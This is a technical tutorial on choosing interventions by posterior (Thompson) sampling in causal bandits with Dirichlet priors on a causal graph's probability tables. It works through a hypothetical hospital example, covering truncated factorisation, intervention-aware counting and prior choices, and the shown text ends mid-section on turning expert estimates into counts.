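# Choosing interventions by posterior sampling with Dirichlet priors over a causal model's probability tables

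## Causal models, interventions and learning by acting

Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, is a method for repeatedly choosing actions whose effects are uncertain. An agent, such as a doctor or a computer program, randomly draws a complete model of how some part of the world works, favoring models it considers more likely. It takes the action that would be best if that model were true, updates its beliefs based on the result, and repeats the process. The method suits causal models because people often know which things influence which but not the probabilities. The agent can represent its uncertainty about those probabilities with Dirichlet distributions, a standard family of distributions over lists of probabilities that sum to one.

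### Graphs and probability tables

A causal graph is a diagram of variables and arrows in which each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. It contains no cycles, so no variable causes itself, even indirectly. The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows into it.

In a hypothetical hospital that treats a single disease, severity Z is 1 for a severe case and 0 for a mild one, treatment X is 1 for patients who get the drug, and recovery Y is 1 for patients who get well. The doctors give the drug mostly to severe cases, so the causal graph has an arrow from Z to X. Severe cases recover less often, so another arrow runs from Z to Y. The drug also affects recovery, so a third runs from X to Y.

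Pearl (2009), in the survey *Causal inference in statistics*, points out that the assumptions of such a diagram lie in the arrows a modeller leaves out. Leaving out an arrow assumes there is no influence, while including one allows for an influence that may be weak or even zero. The hospital graph, for example, has no arrow from recovery back to treatment and no fourth variable that influences two of the other three.

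Each variable also has a conditional probability table, with one row for every combination of its parents' values. These are the hospital's true tables, which the agent does not know:

| Variable | Row (parents' values) | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z (severe) | no parents | 0.4 |
| X (drug) | Z=0 | 0.2 |
| X (drug) | Z=1 | 0.8 |
| Y (recovery) | X=0, Z=0 | 0.7 |
| Y (recovery) | X=1, Z=0 | 0.8 |
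| Y (recovery) | X=0, Z=1 | 0.3 |
| Y (recovery) | X=1, Z=1 | 0.5 |

The probability of 0 in each row is one minus the number given. Multiplying one entry from each variable's table gives the probability of any complete case:

P(z, x, y) = P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z)

The probability that a patient is severe, gets the drug and recovers is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16. In general, the joint distribution is the product, over all variables, of the probability of each one given its parents. Pearl calls this the causal Markov condition. It holds when the graph has no cycles and the unrecorded influences on different variables are independent of each other. For three binary variables with every possible arrow, the product requires seven numbers, the same as an unrestricted distribution. But ten binary variables with at most two parents each need at most 40 numbers, while an unrestricted distribution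 over them needs 1,023.

### Seeing and setting

Suppose the hospital watches a thousand patients without interfering, and the counts come out exactly in proportion.

| Severity | Drug | Patients | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| mild | no | 480 | 336 |
| mild | yes | 120 | 96 |
| severe | no | 80 | 24 |
| severe | yes | 320 | 160 |

The drug raises the recovery rate from 0.7 to 0.8 among mild cases and from 0.3 to 0.5 among severe ones. But the overall rate is lower with the drug (256 of 440 patients, or 0.582) than without it (360 of 560, or 0.643), because 73% of the treated patients are severe cases, against 14% of the untreated. Anyone who compared only the overall rates would wrongly advise against the drug.

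The hospital wants to know what would happen if it gave everyone the drug. Pearl's notation for that is do(X=1): someone sets X to 1 from outside, whatever would usually have determined it. In the graph, an intervention on X removes the arrows into X and leaves all else as it was. In the product, it removes the table for X:

P(z, y | do(X=x)) = P(z) · P(y | x, z)

This is the truncated factorisation. In general, one drops the factor of every variable that the intervention sets, puts the chosen values into the remaining factors, and multiplies. Pearl finds it already implicit in a formula that James Robins published in 1987. Adding up over severity gives the recovery rates:

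- do(X=1): 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68
- do(X=0): 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54
- do(), the passive action, which sets nothing: 616 recoveries in 1,000, or 0.616

So the recovery rate is 14 points higher with the drug, whereas in the raw records it was 6 points lower. Both calculations use the same four recovery probabilities and differ only in the weights. Seeing that a patient got the drug is evidence that the case is severe, so the calculation from the records gives the severe group a weight of 0.73. Giving the drug to everyone changes nobody's severity, so the weight stays at 0.4.

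The mistake happens in practice. Lattimore's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Learning how to act*, describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for asthmatic patients than for others. The model fitted its data well, but asthmatics had a lower risk because doctors treated them aggressively. A hospital that used the predictions to send them home would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive.

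Splitting the records by every available variable can also give the wrong answer. Lattimore gives figures for two drugs against heart disease. A succeeds in 87 of 100 patients and B in 75 of 100, yet B does better among men (70% against 60%) and among women (95% against 94%). If sex influences which drug a patient picks, the truncated factorisation averages over the sexes and gives B a success rate of about 0.83, against 0.77 for A. Suppose instead that the same counts were split by blood pressure. A drug can lower blood pressure, so the arrow would run from drug to blood pressure, the overall figures would be the right ones, and A would be better. The choice of drug therefore depends on the direction of the arrow, which cannot be determined from the counts alone.

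Pearl contrasts untested priors on a model's parameters, whose influence tends to fade as data accumulate, with untested causal assumptions, whose influence stays large at any sample size. A hospital that starts with poor guesses about its seven probabilities will correct them as it collects data, but if it draws an arrow backwards in its causal model, it may keep choosing the wrong drug forever. The calculation also needs a record of severity, and an unrecorded common cause would bias the result.

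### Learning by acting

The hospital does not know the model's probability tables and has to learn them while treating patients, who arrive one at a time. For each patient, a central office picks one of three actions, do(), do(X=0) or do(X=1), before seeing the patient's notes. Under do(), the treating doctor chooses the treatment as usual. Afterwards the office learns the severity, the treatment and the outcome, with recovery as the reward.

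The passive action, do(), can be the best choice because the office cannot set severity, but the doctors can match the drug to it. With the tables above, do() comes second. But if the drug harmed mild cases, so that their recovery rate with it were 0.5 instead of 0.8, do() would give an overall recovery rate of 0.58, compared with 0.54 for treating nobody and 0.50 for treating everybody.

Statisticians call a repeated choice like this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine, and call the actions arms. The difficulty is balancing exploration, which means trying actions to find out how good they are, against exploitation, which means taking the one that looks best. Suppose the first two patients on do(X=1) fail to recover, which happens about one time in ten, and the first on do(X=0) recovers. An office that always took the action with the best recovery rate so far would never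 order the drug for everyone again, because the rate for do(X=1) would stay at zero and the rate for do(X=0) would stay above it.

The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected reward lost by not taking the best action. In the hospital example, do(X=0) has a regret of 0.14 per round and do() has a regret of 0.064. Cumulative regret is the sum of these losses over all rounds, so alternating between drug and no drug for 200 patients would lose 100 × 0.14 = 14 recoveries on average. A good method should at least make the regret per round shrink towards zero, so that cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

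Simple regret measures only the loss from the action the agent recommends at the end of the trial. If the agent recommended do(X=1) in 95% of trials and do(X=0) in the rest, its expected simple regret would be 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007. This measure suits a drug test with a fixed budget and a fixed policy afterwards. Low cumulative regret does not guarantee low simple regret, because an agent that nearly always takes the action it currently rates best gathers little evidence about the others.

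Both measures refer to one true set of tables, whereas Bayesian regret averages cumulative regret over all possible tables, weighted by the agent's prior. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi, 2026) uses it to evaluate posterior sampling on a known causal graph. A method with low Bayesian regret can still do badly if the true tables were improbable under its prior.

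### Thompson's proposal

Posterior sampling dates from 1933, when William R. Thompson suggested a way to divide patients between two treatments. Treatment 1 would go to a share P of the next patients and treatment 2 to the rest, where P is the probability, given the results so far, that treatment 1 is better.

Thompson (1935) restated the reasoning in *On the Theory of Apportionment*. Suppose P is the probability that treatment 1 is better, Q is 1 − P, and a share f of patients gets treatment 1. The risk of giving a patient treatment 1 when it is worse is then Q × f, and the risk of giving treatment 2 when it is worse is P × (1 − f). Setting f = P makes the two risks equal, for a total of 2PQ. With P = 0.8 the total is 0.32, compared with 0.5 for an even split and 0.2 for giving everyone the favourite, which is the smallest possible risk for the next patient. In return for the extra 0.12,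 the trial keeps gathering evidence about the treatment that is behind. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, describe the same benefit, that a good treatment that has had bad luck is never cut off from all future patients.

Calculating P was laborious in the 1930s, so Thompson built a machine out of a cardboard box lid and ball bearings. For a treatment with r failures and s successes he put in r + s + 1 bright balls, and for the other, with r′ failures and s′ successes, r′ + s′ + 1 balls that he had dulled in copper sulphate. He shook them into a line and read from the left. If he met r + 1 bright balls before r′ + 1 dull ones, the next patient got the first treatment. That happens with probability exactly P, so he could randomize correctly without calculating P. In simulated trials of 100 patients, with failure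 rates of 3/4 and 1/2, the worse treatment went to 23 patients in one run and 14 in another. With failure rates of 3/4 and 1/4 it went to 3 and 4. Two runs per setting is weak evidence, but an even split would have given 50 patients the worse treatment.

Trial designs that shift patients between treatments as results come in all trace back to Thompson, according to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020). *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that technology companies rediscovered his rule in the 2000s and use it widely for online optimisation, such as allocating web traffic. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) lists biased estimates of the treatment effect and too many false positives as problems with using the rule in trials. It adds that when treatments differ only slightly, the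 rule can give patients a higher chance of getting the inferior one than an equal split would. Bias and false positives matter less to an agent that only seeks high reward than to someone who wants to publish an effect size. The risk of choosing the inferior treatment matters to the agent too, but the regret from each such choice is small when the treatments differ only slightly.

### Bandits on a causal graph

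In an ordinary bandit problem the agent sees only the reward of the action it took, which carries no information about the other actions. *Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) defined a richer problem in which the agent knows the causal graph. In each round it performs one intervention from an allowed list and then sees the value of every variable it did not set.

Their example is a farmer whose yield depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture, and who can control at most one of these each season. An ordinary bandit method would work here, treating each intervention as a separate arm and ignoring everything except the yield. It would also waste most of the evidence, because a season of irrigation has a temperature too, and its yield bears on whether heat lamps are worth buying. (If the farmer saw the other variables before choosing, the problem would be what the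 field calls a contextual bandit.)

The reason one action can inform the agent about another is that they share rows of the probability tables. Elahi and colleagues illustrate this on the hospital's graph, with age in the place of severity. All three actions leave Z alone, so every patient adds to the estimate of P(Z). The recovery table is shared more unevenly. This is how often each of its rows comes up:

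| Row of the recovery table | do() | do(X=0) | do(X=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X=0, Z=0 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0 |
| X=1, Z=0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.60 |
| X=0, Z=1 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0 |
| X=1, Z=1 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.40 |

Every passive round adds an observation to a row that one of the two interventions depends on, so the office can learn about both without ordering either. It learns slowly this way about severe patients who go without the drug, because doctors usually treat them. Collecting 50 such cases takes about 625 passive rounds, compared with about 125 rounds of do(X=0).

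How much the interventions share data depends on the graph. With a single arrow from X to Y, and X taking K values, do(X=k) adds only to row k, and the problem is an ordinary bandit with K arms. Lattimore and colleagues analysed a more favourable case, in which N binary factors act on the reward and have no causes in common. Observing a factor at some value then gives the same information about the reward as setting it, so each passive round is evidence about N interventions at once. Their method observes without intervening for half of the rounds and uses the other half to set factors to the values that rarely occurred. Its simple regret after T rounds is of order √(m/T), up to a logarithmic factor, where m ranges from 2, when all the factors are evenly balanced, to N, when none of them varies without intervention. Methods that ignore the graph cannot do better than order √(N/T). With 50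 balanced factors, leaving constants and logarithms aside, using the graph cuts the number of rounds needed for a given regret by a factor of 25.

Passive observation can also give no evidence about the effect of an intervention. Lattimore and colleagues describe a chain of variables in which each copies the one before it and the first is always 0 unless someone sets it. Every variable is 0 in passive rounds, so they give no evidence about setting any variable to 1, but a single round of do(X₁=1) gives evidence about doing so for every variable in the chain.

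## Writing and updating beliefs about the probability tables

To learn from its patients, the office needs a way to write down its beliefs about every row of the hospital's tables and a rule for updating those beliefs as records arrive.

The row for recovery among mild cases who get the drug has one unknown, θ, the long-run share of such patients who recover. The office's belief about θ is a probability density on the interval from 0 to 1. To update it by Bayes' rule, the office multiplies the density at each value of θ by the probability of the data at that value, then rescales the result to integrate to one. For most starting densities the result has no simple formula, and the office would have to store and integrate an increasingly complicated curve. If the starting density is a Dirichlet distribution, the office only has to add counts of the observed outcomes to a short list of numbers.

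### The Dirichlet distribution

Suppose a variable has K possible values, and a row gives them the probabilities θ₁, …, θ_K. A Dirichlet distribution over such rows has the density

p(θ₁, …, θ_K) = Γ(A) / (Γ(a₁) ⋯ Γ(a_K)) · θ₁^(a₁−1) ⋯ θ_K^(a_K−1)

The a's are positive numbers, one for each value, and A is their sum, the total count. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(1) = 1 and Γ(x+1) = x·Γ(x). The fraction in front only makes the density integrate to one. With K = 2 this is the Beta distribution. In Beta(a, b), a is the count for the value 1 and b is the count for the value 0. Beta(1, 1) is flat because both exponents are zero.

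To find the mean of θ_k, multiply the density by θ_k and integrate. The integrand has the same form as before, with a_k raised by one, so the answer is a ratio of two normalising fractions:

mean of θ_k = Γ(A) · Γ(a_k+1) / (Γ(a_k) · Γ(A+1)) = a_k / A

Multiplying by θ_k twice gives a_k(a_k+1) / (A(A+1)) for the mean of the square. Subtracting the square of the mean leaves

variance of θ_k = m(1−m) / (A+1), where m = a_k / A

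The proportions among the a's determine the mean, and for a given mean, their sum determines how sure the office is. Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) both have a mean of 0.8, but their standard deviations are 0.12 and 0.04.

Suppose that N cases fall in this row and N_k of them have value k. If the cases are independent given θ, their probability is θ₁^N₁ ⋯ θ_K^N_K. Multiplying this by the prior density adds the exponents, and the result, once normalized, is again a Dirichlet density, with a_k + N_k in place of a_k. Statisticians call a family of priors conjugate when the posterior stays in the family. The order of the cases does not matter, and each new case raises one of the a's by one. The a's are called prior counts because they act like cases that the office had seen before any data, although they need not be whole numbers.

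The probability that the next case in the row has value k is the posterior mean, (a_k + N_k) / (A + N), because the office averages θ_k over its beliefs about θ. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) derives this for a thumbtack that lands on its head or its point. The formula is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency, with weights A and N.

Some beliefs cannot be expressed as a single Dirichlet distribution. In the same tutorial, the thumbtack may come from a magic shop, so it is probably weighted heavily towards one side, but nobody knows which. The tutorial uses a mixture prior: 40% Beta(20, 1), 40% Beta(1, 20) and 20% Beta(2, 2). No single Beta density has peaks near both ends and a hump in the middle. Each component of the mixture still updates by counting, while the weights shift towards the components that gave the data higher probability.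 With this prior, one toss raises the probability of the same result on the next toss from 0.5 to 0.85.

### One Dirichlet for each row

The office gives each of the seven rows in the hospital's tables its own Dirichlet distribution and assumes that its beliefs about different rows are independent. The density over all the unknown probabilities is then a product,

p(θ) = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ Dir(θᵢⱼ | aᵢⱼ₁, …, aᵢⱼ_K)

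where i runs over the variables, j runs over the combinations of parent values, and θᵢⱼ is the list of probabilities in that row.

This assumption, parameter independence, has two parts. Global independence applies across the tables of different variables, so learning exactly how often doctors prescribe the drug would not change the office's beliefs about recovery rates. Local independence applies across the rows of one table, so learning the exact recovery rate of treated mild cases would not change the office's beliefs about the rate for treated severe cases.

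Heckerman's tutorial credits the assumption to Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen (1990), in *Sequential updating of conditional probabilities on directed graphical structures*. They wanted expert systems to improve as cases accumulated, and showed that the graph allows the updating to be done locally. Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993), in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, use a real medical network to explain how case records can be used to revise an expert system's initial subjective probabilities.

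Each row of a probability table can be updated separately because the probability of a complete record is a product with one entry from each variable's table. Over a data set, the entry θᵢⱼₖ appears in the product Nᵢⱼₖ times, where Nᵢⱼₖ is the number of records in which variable i had value k while its parents had combination j. The prior and the probability of the data are both products over rows, so the posterior is too. The rows therefore stay independent, and the posterior for row ij is Dir(aᵢⱼ₁ + Nᵢⱼ₁, …, aᵢⱼ_K + Nᵢⱼ_K). The records must be complete because a missing value can turn a row's posterior into a mixture of Dirichlets. The same difficulty arises with hidden common causes.

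Under this assumption, the office needs to store only 14 numbers, and each passively observed patient changes three of them. The office can draw a complete model from its beliefs by drawing each row separately. It can also compute an expected reward without integration. The reward of do(X=1) is a sum of products, each multiplying one entry from the severity row by one from a recovery row. The two entries are independent, so the mean of each product is the product of their means.

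### A hundred passive records

Suppose the office starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior for every row and then receives 100 passive records. Of the 60 mild cases, 12 got the drug and 10 of those recovered, while 48 went untreated and 34 of those recovered. Of the 40 severe cases, 32 got the drug and 16 of those recovered, while 8 went untreated and 2 of those recovered.

| Row | Records with 1 | Records with 0 | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation |
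|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z (severe) | 40 | 60 | Beta(41, 61) | 0.402 | 0.048 |
| X (drug), Z=0 | 12 | 48 | Beta(13, 49) | 0.210 | 0.051 |
| X (drug), Z=1 | 32 | 8 | Beta(33, 9) | 0.786 | 0.063 |
| Y (recovery), X=0, Z=0 | 34 | 14 | Beta(35, 15) | 0.700 | 0.064 |
| Y (recovery), X=1, Z=0 | 10 | 2 | Beta(11, 3) | 0.786 | 0.106 |
| Y (recovery), X=0, Z=1 | 2 | 6 | Beta(3, 7) | 0.300 | 0.138 |
| Y (recovery), X=1, Z=1 | 16 | 16 | Beta(17, 17) | 0.500 | 0.085 |

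As in the larger set of records, the raw comparison goes against the drug: 26 of 44 treated patients recovered (0.591), against 36 of 56 untreated ones (0.643). The truncated factorisation, with the posterior means put in, gives

- do(X=1): (61/102) × (11/14) + (41/102) × (17/34) = 0.671
- do(X=0): (61/102) × (35/50) + (41/102) × (3/10) = 0.539
- do(): 0.613

Using observed frequencies instead of posterior means would have given 0.700 for treating and 0.525 for not treating. The flat prior adds one imaginary recovery and one imaginary failure to each row, which changes the estimates most in rows with few records. It lowers the recovery rate for treated mild cases from 10/12 to 11/14 and raises the rate for untreated severe cases from 2/8 to 3/10.

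The two rewards each have a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the gap of 0.13 between them is still quite uncertain. About three quarters of the variance for do(X=1) comes from the row for treated mild cases, and over 60% of the variance for do(X=0) comes from the row for untreated severe cases. Passive records fill both rows slowly.

The office needs the whole distribution, not only its mean, even for some simple predictions. The probability that the next treated mild case recovers is 11/14. The probability that the next two both recover is (11/14) × (12/15) = 0.629, because the first recovery raises the estimate for the second. Squaring the mean would instead give 0.617.

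### Why Dirichlet, and when independence fails

Researchers usually chose Dirichlet priors for convenience. *Learning Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering, 1994) lists five assumptions behind the earlier work on learning networks from data: the records are independent draws from some network with discrete variables, the rows are independent, the records are complete, a variable with the same parents in two graphs has the same prior in both, and each row has a Dirichlet prior. The fourth matters only once the agent is uncertain about the graph. Geiger and Heckerman (1995) then found that the Dirichlet assumption follows from others, in *A Characterization of the Dirichlet Distribution with Application to Learning Bayesian Networks*.

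Geiger and Heckerman's theorem concerns two discrete variables, s and t, whose joint distribution can be divided into rows in two ways, as P(s)·P(t | s) or as P(t)·P(s | t). If the prior density is positive everywhere and the rows are independent under both divisions, the prior on the joint distribution must be a Dirichlet. Independence lets the prior density be written as a product of functions of the individual rows under each division, and setting the two products equal gives an equation between unknown functions. Geiger and Heckerman prove that any positive solution has derivatives of every order, differentiate the equation repeatedly, and solve the resulting differential equation. Massam and Wesołowski (2014), in *A New Prior for Discrete DAG Models*, reach the same conclusion without assuming that a density exists.

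With a known causal graph, the hospital's Dirichlet rows are a modelling choice and do not follow from the theorem. The theorem needs parameter independence in both directions, and the argument for that is that s → t and t → s express the same statistical dependence. Geiger and Heckerman point out that this equivalence fails for causal networks, where the two arrows mean different things. The office knows that severity influences treatment, and it has no reason to hold independent beliefs about the rows of a table that gives severity conditional on treatment. Elahi and colleagues also describe parameter independence as an assumption that keeps the computation manageable.

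Not meeting the theorem's conditions has an advantage. A single Dirichlet over the joint distribution has only one total count, so an agent using it could not be sure about severity while unsure about the drug. Geiger and Heckerman consider the usual independence assumptions inappropriate when one such count cannot describe what a person knows. Massam and Wesołowski gain some freedom by requiring independence only for graphs that respect the arrows an expert has fixed. When the whole causal graph is fixed, each row can have its own total. The hospital could use Beta(400, 600) for severity, based on years of admissions, and Beta(1, 1) for each row of a new drug. Even flat priors on every row are incompatible with a joint Dirichlet. For an arrow from X to Y, a count of 1 in each of the four joint cells gives flat rows for Y but Beta(2, 2) for X.

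Local independence is implausible when similar patients respond alike. Suppose doctors think a new drug is equally likely to work, in which case 80% of treated patients recover whatever their severity, or to fail, in which case 40% do. Before any data, the probability that a treated severe case recovers is 0.6. If one treated mild case recovers, the probability that the drug works rises to 2/3, which raises the probability of recovery for a treated severe case to 0.667, whereas with independent rows it would stay at 0.6.

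Treating the rows as independent does not bias the estimates in the long run, because each row's own records eventually outweigh its prior, but it makes learning slow. If the hospital recorded ten binary features for each patient instead of one, the recovery table would have 2,048 rows, and most would still have no records after a thousand patients.

Geiger and Heckerman's analysis also shows that, for two binary variables, if only global independence holds in both directions, the prior can be a Dirichlet density multiplied by any positive function of the odds ratio, which measures how strongly the variables are associated. A function that peaks at an odds ratio of 1 would express the belief that the drug probably does little, so recoveries among treated patients would raise the estimated recovery rate for untreated ones. The office could then no longer update each row separately. *Parameter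 Priors for Directed Acyclic Graphical Models* (1999) suggests that with three or more variables, global independence in all directions seems to be enough to force a Dirichlet prior.

Global independence can fail too. If doctors give the drug to 80% of severe cases, they presumably have reasons, so their habit is some evidence that the drug helps. An agent with independent tables learns the habit precisely but doesn't use it to update its beliefs about recovery.

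Another kind of dependence, between the outcomes one person would have under different choices, is harmless here. Heckerman (1995), in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks*, gives the example of a smoker who quits and still gets lung cancer. That person would probably have got it by continuing as well, so the two outcomes are not independent. An analyst who assumes they are will give wrong answers about what would have happened to that person, but can still learn the correct cancer rates for people who quit and people who continue. The office needs only these kinds of rates.

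### Counting after an intervention

When the office orders the drug for a patient, the record still contains a value for treatment, but the office must not count that value in the treatment table. The truncated factorisation leaves that table out, so the probability of the rest of the record is an entry from the severity row times an entry from one recovery row. Multiplying the prior by this probability adds 1 to an exponent in each of those two rows and leaves both treatment rows unchanged. The office's choice of action also depends on earlier records, but given those records, the probability that it picks do(X=1) is the same whatever the true tables are, so it cancels when the posterior is normalised.

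*Causal Discovery from a Mixture of Experimental and Observational Data* (Cooper and Yoo, 1999) gives the general rule that Nᵢⱼₖ counts the records in which variable i was passively observed at value k while its parents had combination j. How the parents got their values doesn't matter, so a recovery after do(X=1) counts in the same row as a recovery after a doctor chose the drug. In the paper's example, an arrow runs from one binary variable to another, and an experimenter sets some of the values in 11 records. The first variable's table gets 9 observations and the second's gets 7, because the experimenter set the first variable in 2 records and the second in 4.

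Heckerman's 1995 paper derives the rule from the graph by removing the arrows into the variable that someone set, then updating the rest as if all the data were passively observed. The rows that a record updates therefore depend on the direction of the arrows. Suppose an experimenter sets x to 1 and observes y = 1. If x causes y, the record updates the row of y's table for x = 1. If y causes x, the record updates the only row of y's table, since y has no parents, and gives no evidence about how x responds to y. The same reasoning applies to other representations of cause and effect. *Active learning of causal probability trees* (Herlau, 2022) represents a causal process as a tree of successive random choices with Dirichlet priors on the branches, and does not count branches that an intervention forced.

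The rule assumes that the intervention changes the chosen variable and affects others only through the arrows out of it. In Heckerman's example, someone wants to disable a car's battery. Draining the battery fluid onto the ground directly changes only the battery. Blowing up the car also empties the fuel tank, so it does not count as setting the battery to "bad". Similarly, if patients under do(X=1) also got extra nursing, their recoveries would not belong in the same table rows as those of patients whose doctors chose the drug.

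People may also not follow the order. To handle a volunteer who declines an assigned drug, Cooper and Yoo add a variable for what the experimenter wanted, with one extra value for "only observe". This variable becomes a parent of treatment, and every record then updates the tables in the ordinary way. In the hospital, the treatment table would grow from two rows to six, one for each combination of two severities and three possible instructions. The simpler rule is the special case in which patients always follow the order, so the rows for the two orders contain only zeros and ones and there is nothing to learn about them.

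Suppose the next patient gets do(X=1), turns out to be a mild case, and recovers. The office updates the tables as follows:

- Severity: it observed a mild case, so Beta(41, 61) becomes Beta(41, 62).
- Treatment: it set this variable, so the two rows stay at Beta(13, 49) and Beta(33, 9).
- Recovery: the patient was a treated mild case, so Beta(11, 3) becomes Beta(12, 3). The other three rows stay the same.

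The mean reward of do(X=1) rises from 0.671 to 0.681. The mean reward of do(X=0) also rises, from 0.539 to 0.541, because mild cases now seem slightly more common.

If the office had counted the drug as an observation, it would have changed the first treatment row to Beta(14, 49) and raised the estimated share of mild cases that doctors treat from 0.210 to 0.222. The estimates for do(X=1) and do(X=0) would still be correct, because neither uses the treatment table, but the estimate for do() would drift. After 200 patients on do(X=1), 120 of them mild and 80 severe, most of the table's counts would come from the office's own orders, and the estimated treated share would be 0.73 for mild cases and 0.93 for severe ones.

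This can change which action looks best. In the version of the hospital where the drug harms mild cases, do() is the best action, with a reward of 0.58, against 0.54 for do(X=0) and 0.50 for do(X=1). With the miscounted treatment table and the true values everywhere else, the estimate for do() is 0.526, so the office would switch to do(X=0). Continuing with do(X=0) would not correct the mistake, because the office would count those orders too. The estimate for do() would rise towards 0.54 without ever passing it.

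Miscounting does no harm if the agent never needs the affected table to predict the outcome of an allowed action. *Playing against Nature* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2018) describes an agent with Dirichlet beliefs that chooses between a pill and surgery for a patient with one of two diseases. The update rule makes no exception for variables that the agent set. But treatment has no parents in the graph and the agent always sets it, so the agent never needs the treatment table to predict whether a patient will live.

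Counting set values as observed causes wider errors in a longer graph. An agent that does this and often sets the middle variable of a chain to 1 will come to believe that the variable is usually 1 whatever the one before it does, and so will misjudge every intervention earlier in the chain. *Exploring Online Learning Algorithms for Causal Bandits*, a small student course project at IIT Bombay by Shah, Didwania and colleagues, compared two programs on such a chain. Both usually took the action that looked best and occasionally tried a random one. One kept a separate count table for each variable and skipped the table of whichever variable it had set. The other put every record into a single shared table without correcting for interventions. Over 10,000 rounds, the uncorrected program's regret ran into the thousands, while the corrected program's regret on the same graph was at most a few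 hundred. The programs also organised their tables differently, so the comparison illustrates the error but doesn't show how much of the gap came from miscounting alone.

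## Setting the prior and checking what it implies

The office started with a Beta(1, 1) prior in every row, then added its hundred passive records. Different starting counts would have given different estimates. Any choice of counts also implies beliefs, before the first patient arrives, about how much the drug matters and which action is best.

### Uniform, Jeffreys and BDeu counts

When nobody has specific knowledge, modellers usually follow one of three rules. The uniform rule puts a count of 1 in every cell of a table, which makes every possible row of probabilities equally likely. The Jeffreys rule puts 1/2 in every cell, and it leads to the same beliefs whether one writes the unknown as a probability or as odds. The BDeu rule (Bayesian Dirichlet equivalent uniform) fixes the number of imaginary records behind the whole table, called the equivalent sample size α, and divides it equally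 among the cells. A variable with r values and q combinations of parent values therefore gets α/(r·q) per cell. The most common choice is α = 1, according to *Hierarchical Multinomial-Dirichlet model for the estimation of conditional probability tables* (Azzimonti, Corani and Zaffalon, 2017), while the software package bnlearn defaults to 10.

With α = 1, the hospital's severity table has two cells and gets 0.5 in each. The treatment table gets 0.25 in each of its four cells, and the recovery table gets 0.125 in each of its eight. For one row of the recovery table, the three rules give:

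| Rule | Row prior | Standard deviation | Chance that the rate is below 0.1 or above 0.9 | Estimate after one recovery | Chance of drawing a rate above 0.5 after two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Beta(1, 1) | 0.289 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.125 |
| Jeffreys | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.354 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.076 |
| BDeu, α = 1 | Beta(0.125, 0.125) | 0.447 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.023 |

A count below 1 gives its entry a negative exponent in the Dirichlet density, so the density rises without limit as that entry approaches zero. When both counts in a two-value row are below 1, the density is highest near 0 and 1. Silander, Kontkanen and Myllymäki (2012), in *On Sensitivity of the MAP Bayesian Network Structure*, describe such counts as disbelief that the outcomes are equally likely. Under BDeu, the counts shrink as the table grows. If the hospital recorded ten binary features, each cell of the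 recovery table would get a count of 1/4,096, and about 99.9% of the prior for each row would lie below 0.01 or above 0.99. A single recovery would then move the estimated recovery probability for its row from 0.5 to 0.9998.

This matters to an agent that acts on draws from its beliefs. Half of all treated severe cases fail to recover, so in one office in four, neither of the first two recovers. After that, an office using flat rows would still draw a recovery rate above 0.5 for such patients one time in eight. An office using BDeu rows would do so about one time in 44, and would be much slower to try the drug on them again.

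The differences shrink as a row gains records, but they remain after the hundred passive records. At that point, the estimated gap between do(X=1) and do(X=0) is 0.132 with the uniform counts and 0.169 with the BDeu counts, compared with a true gap of 0.14.

BDeu became popular for comparing graphs. Passive records cannot distinguish X → Y from Y → X, so many statisticians want both graphs to get the same score. *Joint structure learning and causal effect estimation for categorical graphical models* (2023) gives this as the reason for choosing the prior counts with care. An office that already knows its graph does not benefit from giving both graphs the same score.

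Even for its original purpose, the rule is sensitive to the choice of α. Silander and colleagues searched for the best-scoring graph in 20 data sets while varying α. On a breast cancer data set, α = 1.00, 1.02 and 1.04 gave graphs with 12, 13 and 14 arrows. On a yeast data set, they could get any number of arrows from 0 to 36 by using extreme values of α. Even with 32,561 census records, α = 2, 4, 8 and 16 gave four different graphs. They traced one of the breast cancer arrows to the score's penalty for each added parent, which falls as α rises. Adding that arrow changed the score by −0.09 at α = 1.00 and by +0.02 at α = 1.02.

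Scutari (2017), in *Beyond Uniform Priors in Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, reviews further evidence that BDeu is far from non-informative. One cause is that parent combinations missing from the data drop out of the score, along with their share of α. If the hospital had never seen an untreated severe case, its recovery table would have an effective sample size of 3/4 instead of 1, which weakens the prior and favours spurious arrows. *Learning networks determined by the ratio of prior and data* (2012) proves that as α grows without limit, the learned graph approaches one with every possible arrow. Silander and colleagues tentatively suggest setting α to the average number of values per variable, which would be 2 for the hospital.

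Even when the graph is fixed, the estimates are sensitive to the prior count. Dombowsky and Dunson (2025), in *Learning discrete Bayesian networks with hierarchical Dirichlet shrinkage*, simulated 25 records of a binary variable whose parent has six values. In one row of the probability table, all 3 cases had the value 1. The estimated probability of a 1 in that row is 0.997 with a count of 0.01 per cell, 0.8 with a count of 1, and 0.507 with a count of 100. In another row, 1 of 3 cases had the value 1. The small count gave the better estimate for the first row and the worse one for the second, so no single count suited the whole table. Dombowsky and Dunson add that modellers have little practical guidance on choosing the count.

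### From an expert's estimate to counts

A doctor who can give a recovery rate and say how sure of it they are has given the office a Beta prior. If the estimate is m and its standard deviation is s, the variance formula for the Beta distribution gives the total count:

A = m(1−m)/s² − 1

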